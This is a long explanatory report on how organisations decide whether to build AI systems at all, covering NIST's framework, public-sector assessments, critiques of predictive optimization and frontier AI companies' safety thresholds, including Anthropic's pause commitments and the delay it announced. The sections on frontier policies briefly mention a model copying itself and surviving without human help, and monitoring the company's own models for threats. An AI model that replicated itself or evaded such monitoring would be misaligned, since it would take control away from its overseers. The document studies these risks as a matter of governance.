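NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To map a system, an organisation works out what it is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes this work as preparation for an "initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system, so the decision can come before anything is built.

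NIST's companion guide, the Playbook, gives the criteria in its *Map* chapter. It suggests that teams look for alternatives without AI and set a maximum level of risk above which they will not deploy the system. Teams may also consider a "no-go" if the risks are too difficult to map. The decision should stay independent of anybody's "vested financial or reputational interests".

City officials would compare the software with alternatives such as random checks or a clearer application form. They would also estimate that it would produce 2,475 false flags. NIST lets the organisation decide how many to tolerate. The project would stop if the city had set a maximum of 500 beforehand, but it would go ahead if the city waited for the estimate and then set the maximum at 3,000.

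NIST makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. In the city, that executive could easily be the head of the welfare department, who asked for the software. NIST's advice about vested interests is sound, but it doesn't require an outside decision-maker, so each organisation has to work out how to follow it.

In the final version, organisations assess impacts "both potentially beneficial and harmful", as the trade group BSA had wanted. This is reasonable, since organisations that ignored benefits would reject nearly every project.

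The framework is voluntary, and organisations may pick the parts that suit them, so an organisation could adopt most of it without ever making the go/no-go decision. NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards, so the wording on refusal may change.

### 132 questions for public agencies

Kawakami and colleagues wanted to help public agencies decide whether to develop a tool at all. Over eight months they worked with 32 people, including agency leaders, developers and frontline workers, from four US agencies and three community advocacy groups. Together they produced 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency would govern the tool.

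One team had already faced something like the city's proposal. Its leaders wanted a model to "find fraud where there wasn't already suspicion of fraud", and a developer felt the leaders mainly saw it as a cool thing to try. The team tried to steer them away from it because the model would have produced many false positives, each leading to an intrusive investigation, and more referrals than anyone could investigate. These were good objections, but participants said they had no structured opportunity to raise such concerns early.

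The guidebook includes a point at which a project can be refused. The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses the topics and invites people to a workshop. Afterwards the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks and the main counterarguments. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments.

For one question, staff imagine that the tool does its job perfectly and consider what new problems this might cause elsewhere. This is a good question for the city because making the tool more accurate wouldn't solve those problems. Even a flawless fraud detector might frighten eligible people out of claiming. Another question is whether the people affected could take legal action.

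The workshop ends in a recommendation, though, and the guidebook doesn't require anyone to follow it. Kawakami and colleagues first planned to require consensus before a project could move forward, but participants thought this impractical and unnecessary. The city could therefore record that half its caseworkers opposed the software and still buy it, although publishing the report would make that decision embarrassing.

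The guidebook's four success criteria are better communication, earlier attention to resources, more weight for ethical questions, and tools that fit the work. The criteria do not include whether agencies drop bad projects. The agencies planned trials of the guidebook, but none had taken place when the paper appeared.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), a newer guide for organisations without large technical teams, likewise advises them to seek public input as early as possible, ideally while still conceiving the project. It presents early input as a chance to "reimagine a project" or mitigate its failures before deployment.

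### US federal rules on high-impact AI

US federal agencies have binding rules on AI. In April 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, replaced the previous rules with a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster, but kept some minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. Agencies must presume that software for detecting fraud in government services is high-impact.

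The memorandum doesn't bind cities, so suppose that a federal agency wants the same fraud software. Before deploying it, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit compared with the current process, the quality of the data, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the software reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risks, it "must cease the use of the AI".

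That is a clear duty to stop, which few principles documents contain. But it applies before deployment rather than before development, so the agency may already have paid for the software. The agency can also run a small, short pilot with only the safeguards that are practicable. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, which offers some protection, but the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

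The choice of who signs is the weakest part. Vought encourages agencies to pick officials who are "accountable for the mission outcome", and here that would be the manager who needs to catch more fraud. The independent reviewer can only comment. There is a case for having the manager sign, because the manager understands the work and will take the blame if the software fails. But managers also take the blame for money lost to fraud, and wrongly flagged claimants have much less influence over managers' careers.

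An agency can also decide that a listed use is not high-impact if an official explains why in writing. Screening job applicants is on the list, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August the government's personnel agency said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. The agency with the fraud software might similarly argue that caseworkers only use the score to decide which files to open first.

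| | NIST's framework | Situate AI Guidebook | Federal memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks about the fraud software | Would something other than AI work? Is the risk above our maximum? | What would go wrong even if it worked perfectly? | Is it better than the present process, and can we control the harm? |
| When | Before design, and again later | At the idea stage, and again later | Before deployment |
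| Who answers | The organisation's staff and executives | Leaders, developers and caseworkers | Agency staff, an in-house reviewer and the official who signs |
| What could stop it | A risk above the organisation's own limit | Leaders who accept a negative recommendation | An official who won't sign, or risks that the agency can't reduce |

### The Dutch and Canadian assessments

In 2013 the Netherlands deployed an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, leaving some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data that the parents could not challenge. The prime minister and the whole cabinet resigned over the scandal.

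Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the Dutch interior ministry, which published it in 2021. In the first part, a government body explains why it wants an algorithm at all, including the problem, the aim and the legal basis, before it answers questions about data and design. In the last part, it considers which fundamental rights the algorithm would affect and how seriously, whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the aim justifies the harm.

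These criteria are similar to those in UNESCO's recommendation, but Dutch officials have a procedure for applying them. The city's software might well fail the question about less intrusive methods if random checks found enough fraud. But the assessment is a guide for discussion, and the body that wants the algorithm draws its own conclusion. In 2022 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to make the assessment compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people or help make decisions about them.

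Canada has made its assessment compulsory for federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. A department fills in a questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes live. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels require more safeguards, such as peer review and a final decision by a human.

No score leads automatically to refusal. Level III systems need approval from the department's most senior official, and level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of the federal cabinet. The Board is outside the department and can refuse a system, but the directive doesn't specify when it should.

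The scoring has the odd side effect that a department can get back the decision on a system it wants by promising enough safeguards. Level IV starts above 75%, but those promises earn a 15% reduction, so a system that scored 80% would drop to level III, where the department decides. Safeguards should affect the score, but they don't obviously make an outside opinion less useful.

### Two professional standards

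Engineers can also refuse work for professional reasons. Under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics, as revised in 2018, a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment while in use, "or it should not be deployed".

Members can cite the rule when they refuse a project, but a programmer on the city's project could instead comply simply by scheduling a review every three months. The rule covers deployment, so it would not stop anyone from building the software. The ACM can discipline its members, but it can't prevent the city from hiring another programmer.

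IEEE 7000, a standard published by the engineering body IEEE in 2021, sets out a process for handling ethical concerns during design. A team explores the idea and its context, asks the people affected which values are at stake, ranks those values with management, and turns them into requirements for the system. Sarah Spiekermann, who helped lead work on the standard, lists willingness to forgo an investment on ethical grounds among the principles of this approach. Because the process starts with the idea, a refusal could come early, before much money has been spent. But most of the process turns values into requirements, which concern how to build the system. The organisation's leaders also rank the values, so they largely set the criteria on which they would refuse a project.

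### The case against predicting people's futures

The frameworks mostly let the organisation decide how serious a problem must be to stop a project. Wang and colleagues propose a firmer rule for "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They argue that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. At present, critics have to show that each new system does harm.

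The researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight with serious consequences, including tools that inform decisions on bail, child protection, hiring and loans, and checked each for seven flaws. In the city's software, these might look as follows:

1. A good prediction can lead to a bad decision. Stopping a family's payments might cost the city more in emergency housing than the fraud did.
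2. The data may measure the wrong thing. The city wants to find fraud, but its records show who got caught, including people who misread a form.
3. The software may come from somewhere different. If it learned from claimants in a rich city, it may misjudge those in a poor one.
4. Some events are unpredictable. An honest claimant may start cheating next year after a divorce.
5. Errors may fall more heavily on some groups, and equalising the error rates does not remove the underlying inequality.
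6. People need a way to contest the result. A proper hearing for everyone flagged could use up the staff time that the software was meant to save.
7. People adapt. Organised fraudsters will learn which answers lower their score, and honest claimants probably won't.

Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They argue that redesign can't easily remove the flaws, so new systems will probably have them too. They offer 27 questions for developers and say that developers without satisfactory answers "should not be permitted to move forward".

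The evidence doesn't quite support a presumption against the whole category. The researchers chose the eight systems for their consequences, so the sample may not represent the rest. For one of them, a life insurance tool called Velogica, all the evidence is partial or circumstantial, which the researchers attribute largely to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues write instead that the concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms". This claim fits the evidence better, because they tested whether the systems were as accurate, fair and efficient as their developers promised.

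The definition also leaves room for argument. Software that looks for false statements in existing claims, or copies investigators' past decisions, is not predicting the future. A supplier could describe the city's product in either of these ways. Wang and colleagues expect such borderline cases and say their criticisms apply more strongly the closer a system comes to the definition.

### Systems that cannot do what they claim

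In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) considers a narrower category, "Impossible AI", meaning systems said to perform a task that no AI could perform. Common examples in the literature include detecting criminality or sexuality from a face, reading emotions from expressions, and predicting where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Criminality is the clearest example because it is not a real human trait, so a system has nothing to detect.

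Impossibility is an attractive reason to refuse a project. A product that can't work doesn't have the benefits its supplier claims, so nobody has to weigh them against the harms. The city's fraud software could work, since fraud leaves traces in records. But suppose the supplier also offered to detect lies from claimants' faces during video interviews. The EU started using a system at its border in 2018 that supposedly did this with travellers' "micro-expressions". The city could reject the lie detector for lack of scientific support without paying for a pilot.

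This criterion is hard to apply because it requires proving that something is impossible. Sharma reports that even with emotion recognition, where the science is relatively clear, many people in research and industry see the problem as "a hurdle, not a wall". Predictions about what AI will never do have also often been wrong. The criterion is safest where the fault lies in the thing to be measured, as with criminality, because a better model would not help.

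Sharma suggests, among other things, that international AI principles should call for "no-go" decisions when systems "do not or cannot work as intended", but doesn't try to settle which systems belong in the category or argue that governments should ban them all. Because the wording includes "do not", a city can refuse to buy software until the supplier has shown that it works, without having to prove that it never could.

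### The cost of refusing

Strict criteria will also block some useful systems, and the people who would have benefited may never find out. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) makes a related complaint that regulation such as the EU's AI Act has no mechanism for assessing benefits to society alongside risks. Fourie would keep the focus on risk and add an assessment of how AI could expand what people are able to do.

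If the city's staff checked 2,875 claimants at random, they would expect to find about 29 cheats. The software finds 400 among the same number. Caseworkers who follow their instincts might do better than chance, but they may also pick on people they dislike. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. If reviewers at a gate compare software with perfection rather than with the caseworkers, they may reject a tool that would treat claimants better.

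They reply that developers can overcome the presumption, but must show more when the stakes are higher. A travel agency needs little justification to predict who wants a holiday, but a court that detains people before trial needs a lot, because it imposes a burden on defendants, who can't go elsewhere. The city's software is closer to the court's case, since a false flag hurts claimants and they have only one welfare office.

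Wang and colleagues also say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. They think there are usually alternatives. On a range of tasks, a simple formula that people can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. When Covid vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave priority to broad groups, such as older people and healthcare workers, instead of ranking individuals by predicted risk of death. People could understand those rules and argue about them.

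This answers much but not all of the objection. If nobody knows how well the caseworkers do now, the city can't tell whether the software would be an improvement, and under the presumption it must reject the software. That seems right for a system that can take away someone's rent money, though it will sometimes be a mistake.

A city can also refuse part of a project. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues for developing and deploying decision software with a focus on the intervention, rather than treating it as an isolated prediction task. For the city, this would mean comparing what happens to claimants with and without the software. If a flag leads to a letter asking for a missing document, 2,475 honest people are slightly inconvenienced. If it stops their payments, some of them may lose their homes. The city could accept the version that sends letters and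 refuse the one that stops payments, even though both make the same predictions.

### Who gets to refuse

None of these frameworks requires a private company to decide whether to build a system. NIST's framework and the Situate guidebook are voluntary even for public bodies, and the binding US and Canadian rules cover only federal agencies and departments. Kawakami and colleagues note that US agencies don't have to document their early discussions of AI, and think outside pressure may be needed to make agencies hold these discussions properly.

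Making the frameworks compulsory would not be enough if a project's sponsor still decided whether it went ahead. In the city, the head of welfare might propose the software, appoint the facilitator, set the maximum risk and then decide whether to approve it. Even an honest person would find it hard to refuse the software after months of persuading colleagues that it was a good idea. Defence ministries have the same problem when they review weapons they want to buy.

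One way around this is to let the funder decide. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI Ready* (2024) is a guide to evaluating early-stage proposals for AI in health and human services, and the centre used it to judge responses to an open call that year. A funder outside the agency doesn't need a veto, because it can decline to pay. The city could do something similar by having its auditor approve the fraud software before the council releases any money. The auditor would need protection from the council, though, especially if next year's budget already includes the expected savings.

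## Thresholds for stopping at frontier AI companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that under some conditions they would not build a model at all. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.

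Each company agreed to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If its safeguards could not keep risk below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. The companies were to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

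The pledge covers development, so as written it goes further than Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. But it is voluntary, and each company chooses its own threshold, tests its own models and judges its own safeguards. All sixteen companies could keep the pledge and still stop at very different points or not stop at all.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Companies put the Seoul promise into practice through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models trigger which safeguards or a halt. Anthropic had issued one eight months before the summit. The steps are much the same everywhere. For biological weapons, they might go like this:

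1. The company names a capability that worries it, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold. One of Anthropic's is a model that could "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
3. It tests the model. It might give a planning exercise to 100 graduates who have the model and 100 who don't. If 40 pass in one group and 5 in the other, the model has probably crossed the threshold.
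4. It adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would have to copy. If the safeguards aren't good enough, it holds the model back or stops training.

Google's 2018 list ruled out weapons however well made, but a frontier AI company's framework rules out no model permanently, because better safeguards can always make it acceptable. The company spends most of its effort on making the model safe, and asks whether to have it at all only if that effort fails.

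The company also needs a model to test, and it finds out what a general model can do partly by training it, unlike the invented city, which knew what its street cameras were for before it paid for them. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the company has usually spent most of the money. Testing during training helps. In 2024 Anthropic required a full assessment whenever effective compute, a measure combining computing power and efficiency, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The interval had been three months, which the company said forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

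### Four frameworks compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies. METR did not list Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI among the eight, though all four had policies and had signed the Seoul commitments.

The latest versions from the four best-known developers on METR's list are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026).

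| Framework | What triggers a halt | Training or release | Who decides | Does a rival's conduct loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A "highly capable" model without a strong safety case, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its close rivals all have strong safety measures | Both | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability without adequate safeguards stops release; "Critical" capability stops development too | Both | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse it | Yes, on conditions |
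| Google, April 2026 | A critical capability without an approved safety case | Mainly broad release | An internal governance body | Partly; Google says its security measures need wide adoption to work fully |
| Meta, April 2026 | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Depends on a table of measures; the main text no longer promises to stop development | Company leadership | Perhaps indirectly |

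These thresholds are decision gates, with stated criteria and someone who can refuse, but the people who decide all work for the company that wants to release the model.

OpenAI's framework has the clearest rule for stopping. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company is to stop developing it until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) describes an exception that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are useful, but a company can meet the last one by being slightly more protective than the least protective developer. OpenAI's 2018 charter,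 by contrast, promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

At Google, an internal body must approve a written safety case before a model is deployed broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. An analysis of the April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement. Google says the framework complements its AI principles. Although the company deleted its list of excluded applications in 2025, it has kept a procedure for holding back a dangerous general model.

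In its earlier *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures listed in a table. The corresponding 2026 sentence keeps the measures but drops the words about stopping, so any requirement to stop now has to come from the table. The trigger, however, seems to have become stricter. Meta used to count only models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's release of a similar model could make Meta's acceptable. Meta now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute". This test still measures how much a model adds to what attackers could do, and that amount may shrink if they can already get help elsewhere.

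### Anthropic's pause promise, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic's first revisions kept the promise but changed the conditions that would trigger it. In October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and treated it instead as a reason for more testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before reaching the level below. In May 2025, eight days before launching the first model under its next security standard, it narrowed the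 list of potential thieves that the standard had to protect against. Each change had a technical reason, and some were probably improvements, but they also show how easily a company can change a threshold as a model approaches it.

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei about the limits on Claude's military use, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy altogether. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old version as a set of capability levels with matching safeguards, backed by a commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding standards are in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

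Anthropic called this a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

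Anthropic's argument is a fairly strong form of the familiar one that somebody else will build it anyway, because the company has rivals a few months behind. But it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before anyone had tested it, because keeping it might someday hurt the company.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's defence, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It accepts that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", leaving itself no way to change course later, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied in a LessWrong comment that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling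 Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

Both accounts can be true, since a policy can permit revision while employees sincerely describe it as binding. But the critic has the stronger argument about the promise's purpose. People relied on it to hold under competitive pressure, which was the reason Anthropic gave for dropping it.

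Two commitments to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there are close competitors and all of them can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither commitment applies if a close competitor cannot make such an argument, although an unsafe model seems most likely to go ahead in that situation.

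A pause under the first commitment can also end before the safety work is finished. Anthropic has to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, and every week of delay reduces that lead. If it were four months ahead and its rivals kept up their usual pace, its duty to delay would end within four months, even if the safety work was unfinished.

The company has since strengthened some parts. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the two commitments do not apply. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous too, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the risk report. An extra check makes sense here because the argument from rivals is so convenient. But the trust may be a weak check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's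 share-sale documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

### The findings of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double pace would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

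The company had come close to this threshold over the summer. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, writes that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the company's own example, that would mean a gain of about 76 instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

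On 10 November Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The company now said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its report on the new Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Using forecasts also makes sense if the aim is to decide before building. But Zinner notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

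The finding calls for several kinds of work under Anthropic's policy. The company has to:

- fund ambitious research on security against the best-equipped attackers
- log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and models
- systematically assess whether Claude has dangerous tendencies
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
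- publish its progress in risk reports, with review by at least one independent expert

None of these is a halt. The finding could lead to one indirectly, because a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable", and the two commitments to delay then become relevant. It is unclear whether they already are. Mythos 5.2 is not highly capable by the company's assessment, but the commitment about being in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". That commitment would still apply only if there were clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

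OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. AI reaches it by completing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or when a model is effectively a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI would then have to halt development. Anthropic's threshold is reached much earlier and leads to more monitoring.

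In its other finding, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which is for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to design a new weapon. This finding created no new duties, so the company keeps its existing protections. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend those protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy proposals with governments, but it would not have had to withhold the model. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole provide a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not use the model or steal it to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

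Neither finding required Anthropic to stop, although its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can always order a stop.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that this training required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

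News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) referred to training. The difference matters because Amodei's passage concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so the model did not yet exist.

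This decision came before the model was built, and the project failed to meet a standard, which is rare. It was also a postponement with an expected end, and everyone involved intends to build the model. Anthropic's policy did not call for the postponement, and Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down on its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence against the assumption that investors always punish caution.

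In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) recalled the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. He answered that the size of the risk depends on the builders' choices, so people should ask "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a condition for refusing to build, but it comes with no test, and Anthropic itself would judge whether it had been met.

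Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for future ones. Both disagree with Amodei mostly about how long it will take to learn to build those future systems safely. Slowing down may be enough if this takes a year or two, but a six-week delay makes almost no difference if it takes twenty years.

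### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to turning these frameworks into law. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models apply whether or not a company signs, and signing is a recognised way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

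The code's chapter on safety and security allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Like the Seoul pledge, this rule covers development. If the risks aren't acceptable, the signatory must fix the problem before proceeding and, where necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it. The signatory still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Act also gives the European Commission power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

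California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must explain how they set thresholds and how they take risk assessments into account when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law does not forbid them to train or release any model, however dangerous. But a company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a commitment to halt is legally binding if the framework includes one.

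A company can avoid this by leaving the halt out of its framework. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The document that California enforces can also differ from the one that people argue about. Anthropic covers the state's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. A promise to stop that appears only in the voluntary document may have no legal force.

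New York's legislature went further at first. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying, though not from developing, a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires a published plan and faster reporting of incidents, but leaves the company to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

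### A demand for prohibition

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. None of these laws or frameworks contains such a ban. The proposed ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

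A frontier safety framework allows a company to build until a test gives it a reason to stop. The statement instead prohibits building until scientists and the public, rather than the company's executives, are convinced there is a reason to start. The statement is short and leaves open who would measure the consensus and how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project before its model could do anything remarkable.

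The signatories' proposed ban also faces an objection about evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, a ban could prevent scientists from ever reaching the consensus required to lift it. But he also called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers could keep learning from them for years without building a superintelligence, which is roughly what the signatories are asking for.

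## How often, and why, AI projects are stopped

Anthropic announced its six-week delay in public, which is unusual. Most organisations that drop an AI project don't tell outsiders, so researchers have to reconstruct these decisions from news reports, court records and interviews. Chappidi and Singh started from 160 sources, including academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the reasons for not building an AI system, or for abandoning one, into six kinds:

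- ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance
- feedback from people with a stake in the system, including protests
- trouble during development, such as missing data or a model that performs badly
- organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities or too little support from senior managers
- shortages of money, time, computing power or expertise
- legal and regulatory concerns

They then looked for real cases in two places, and got nearly opposite answers.

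### Incident reports and practitioners' accounts

The AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched its record of how organisations responded for words such as "termination" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They discarded 52, mostly because the case didn't really involve AI or because the organisation had only updated the system or brought it back. Organisations had stopped 77 of the remaining 91 systems (85%) after deployment. They had stopped about 5% at the proposal stage and another 5% at the pilot stage.

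Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI systems, recruiting them through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have been stopped.

| Reason | Incident database, as given in the text (91 cases) | Incident database, as given in the summary table (91 cases) | Survey, abandoned (12 cases) | Survey, went ahead anyway (5 cases) |
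|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 45 | 6 | 2 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Development trouble | 26 | 23 | 11 | 3 |
| Resource shortages | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

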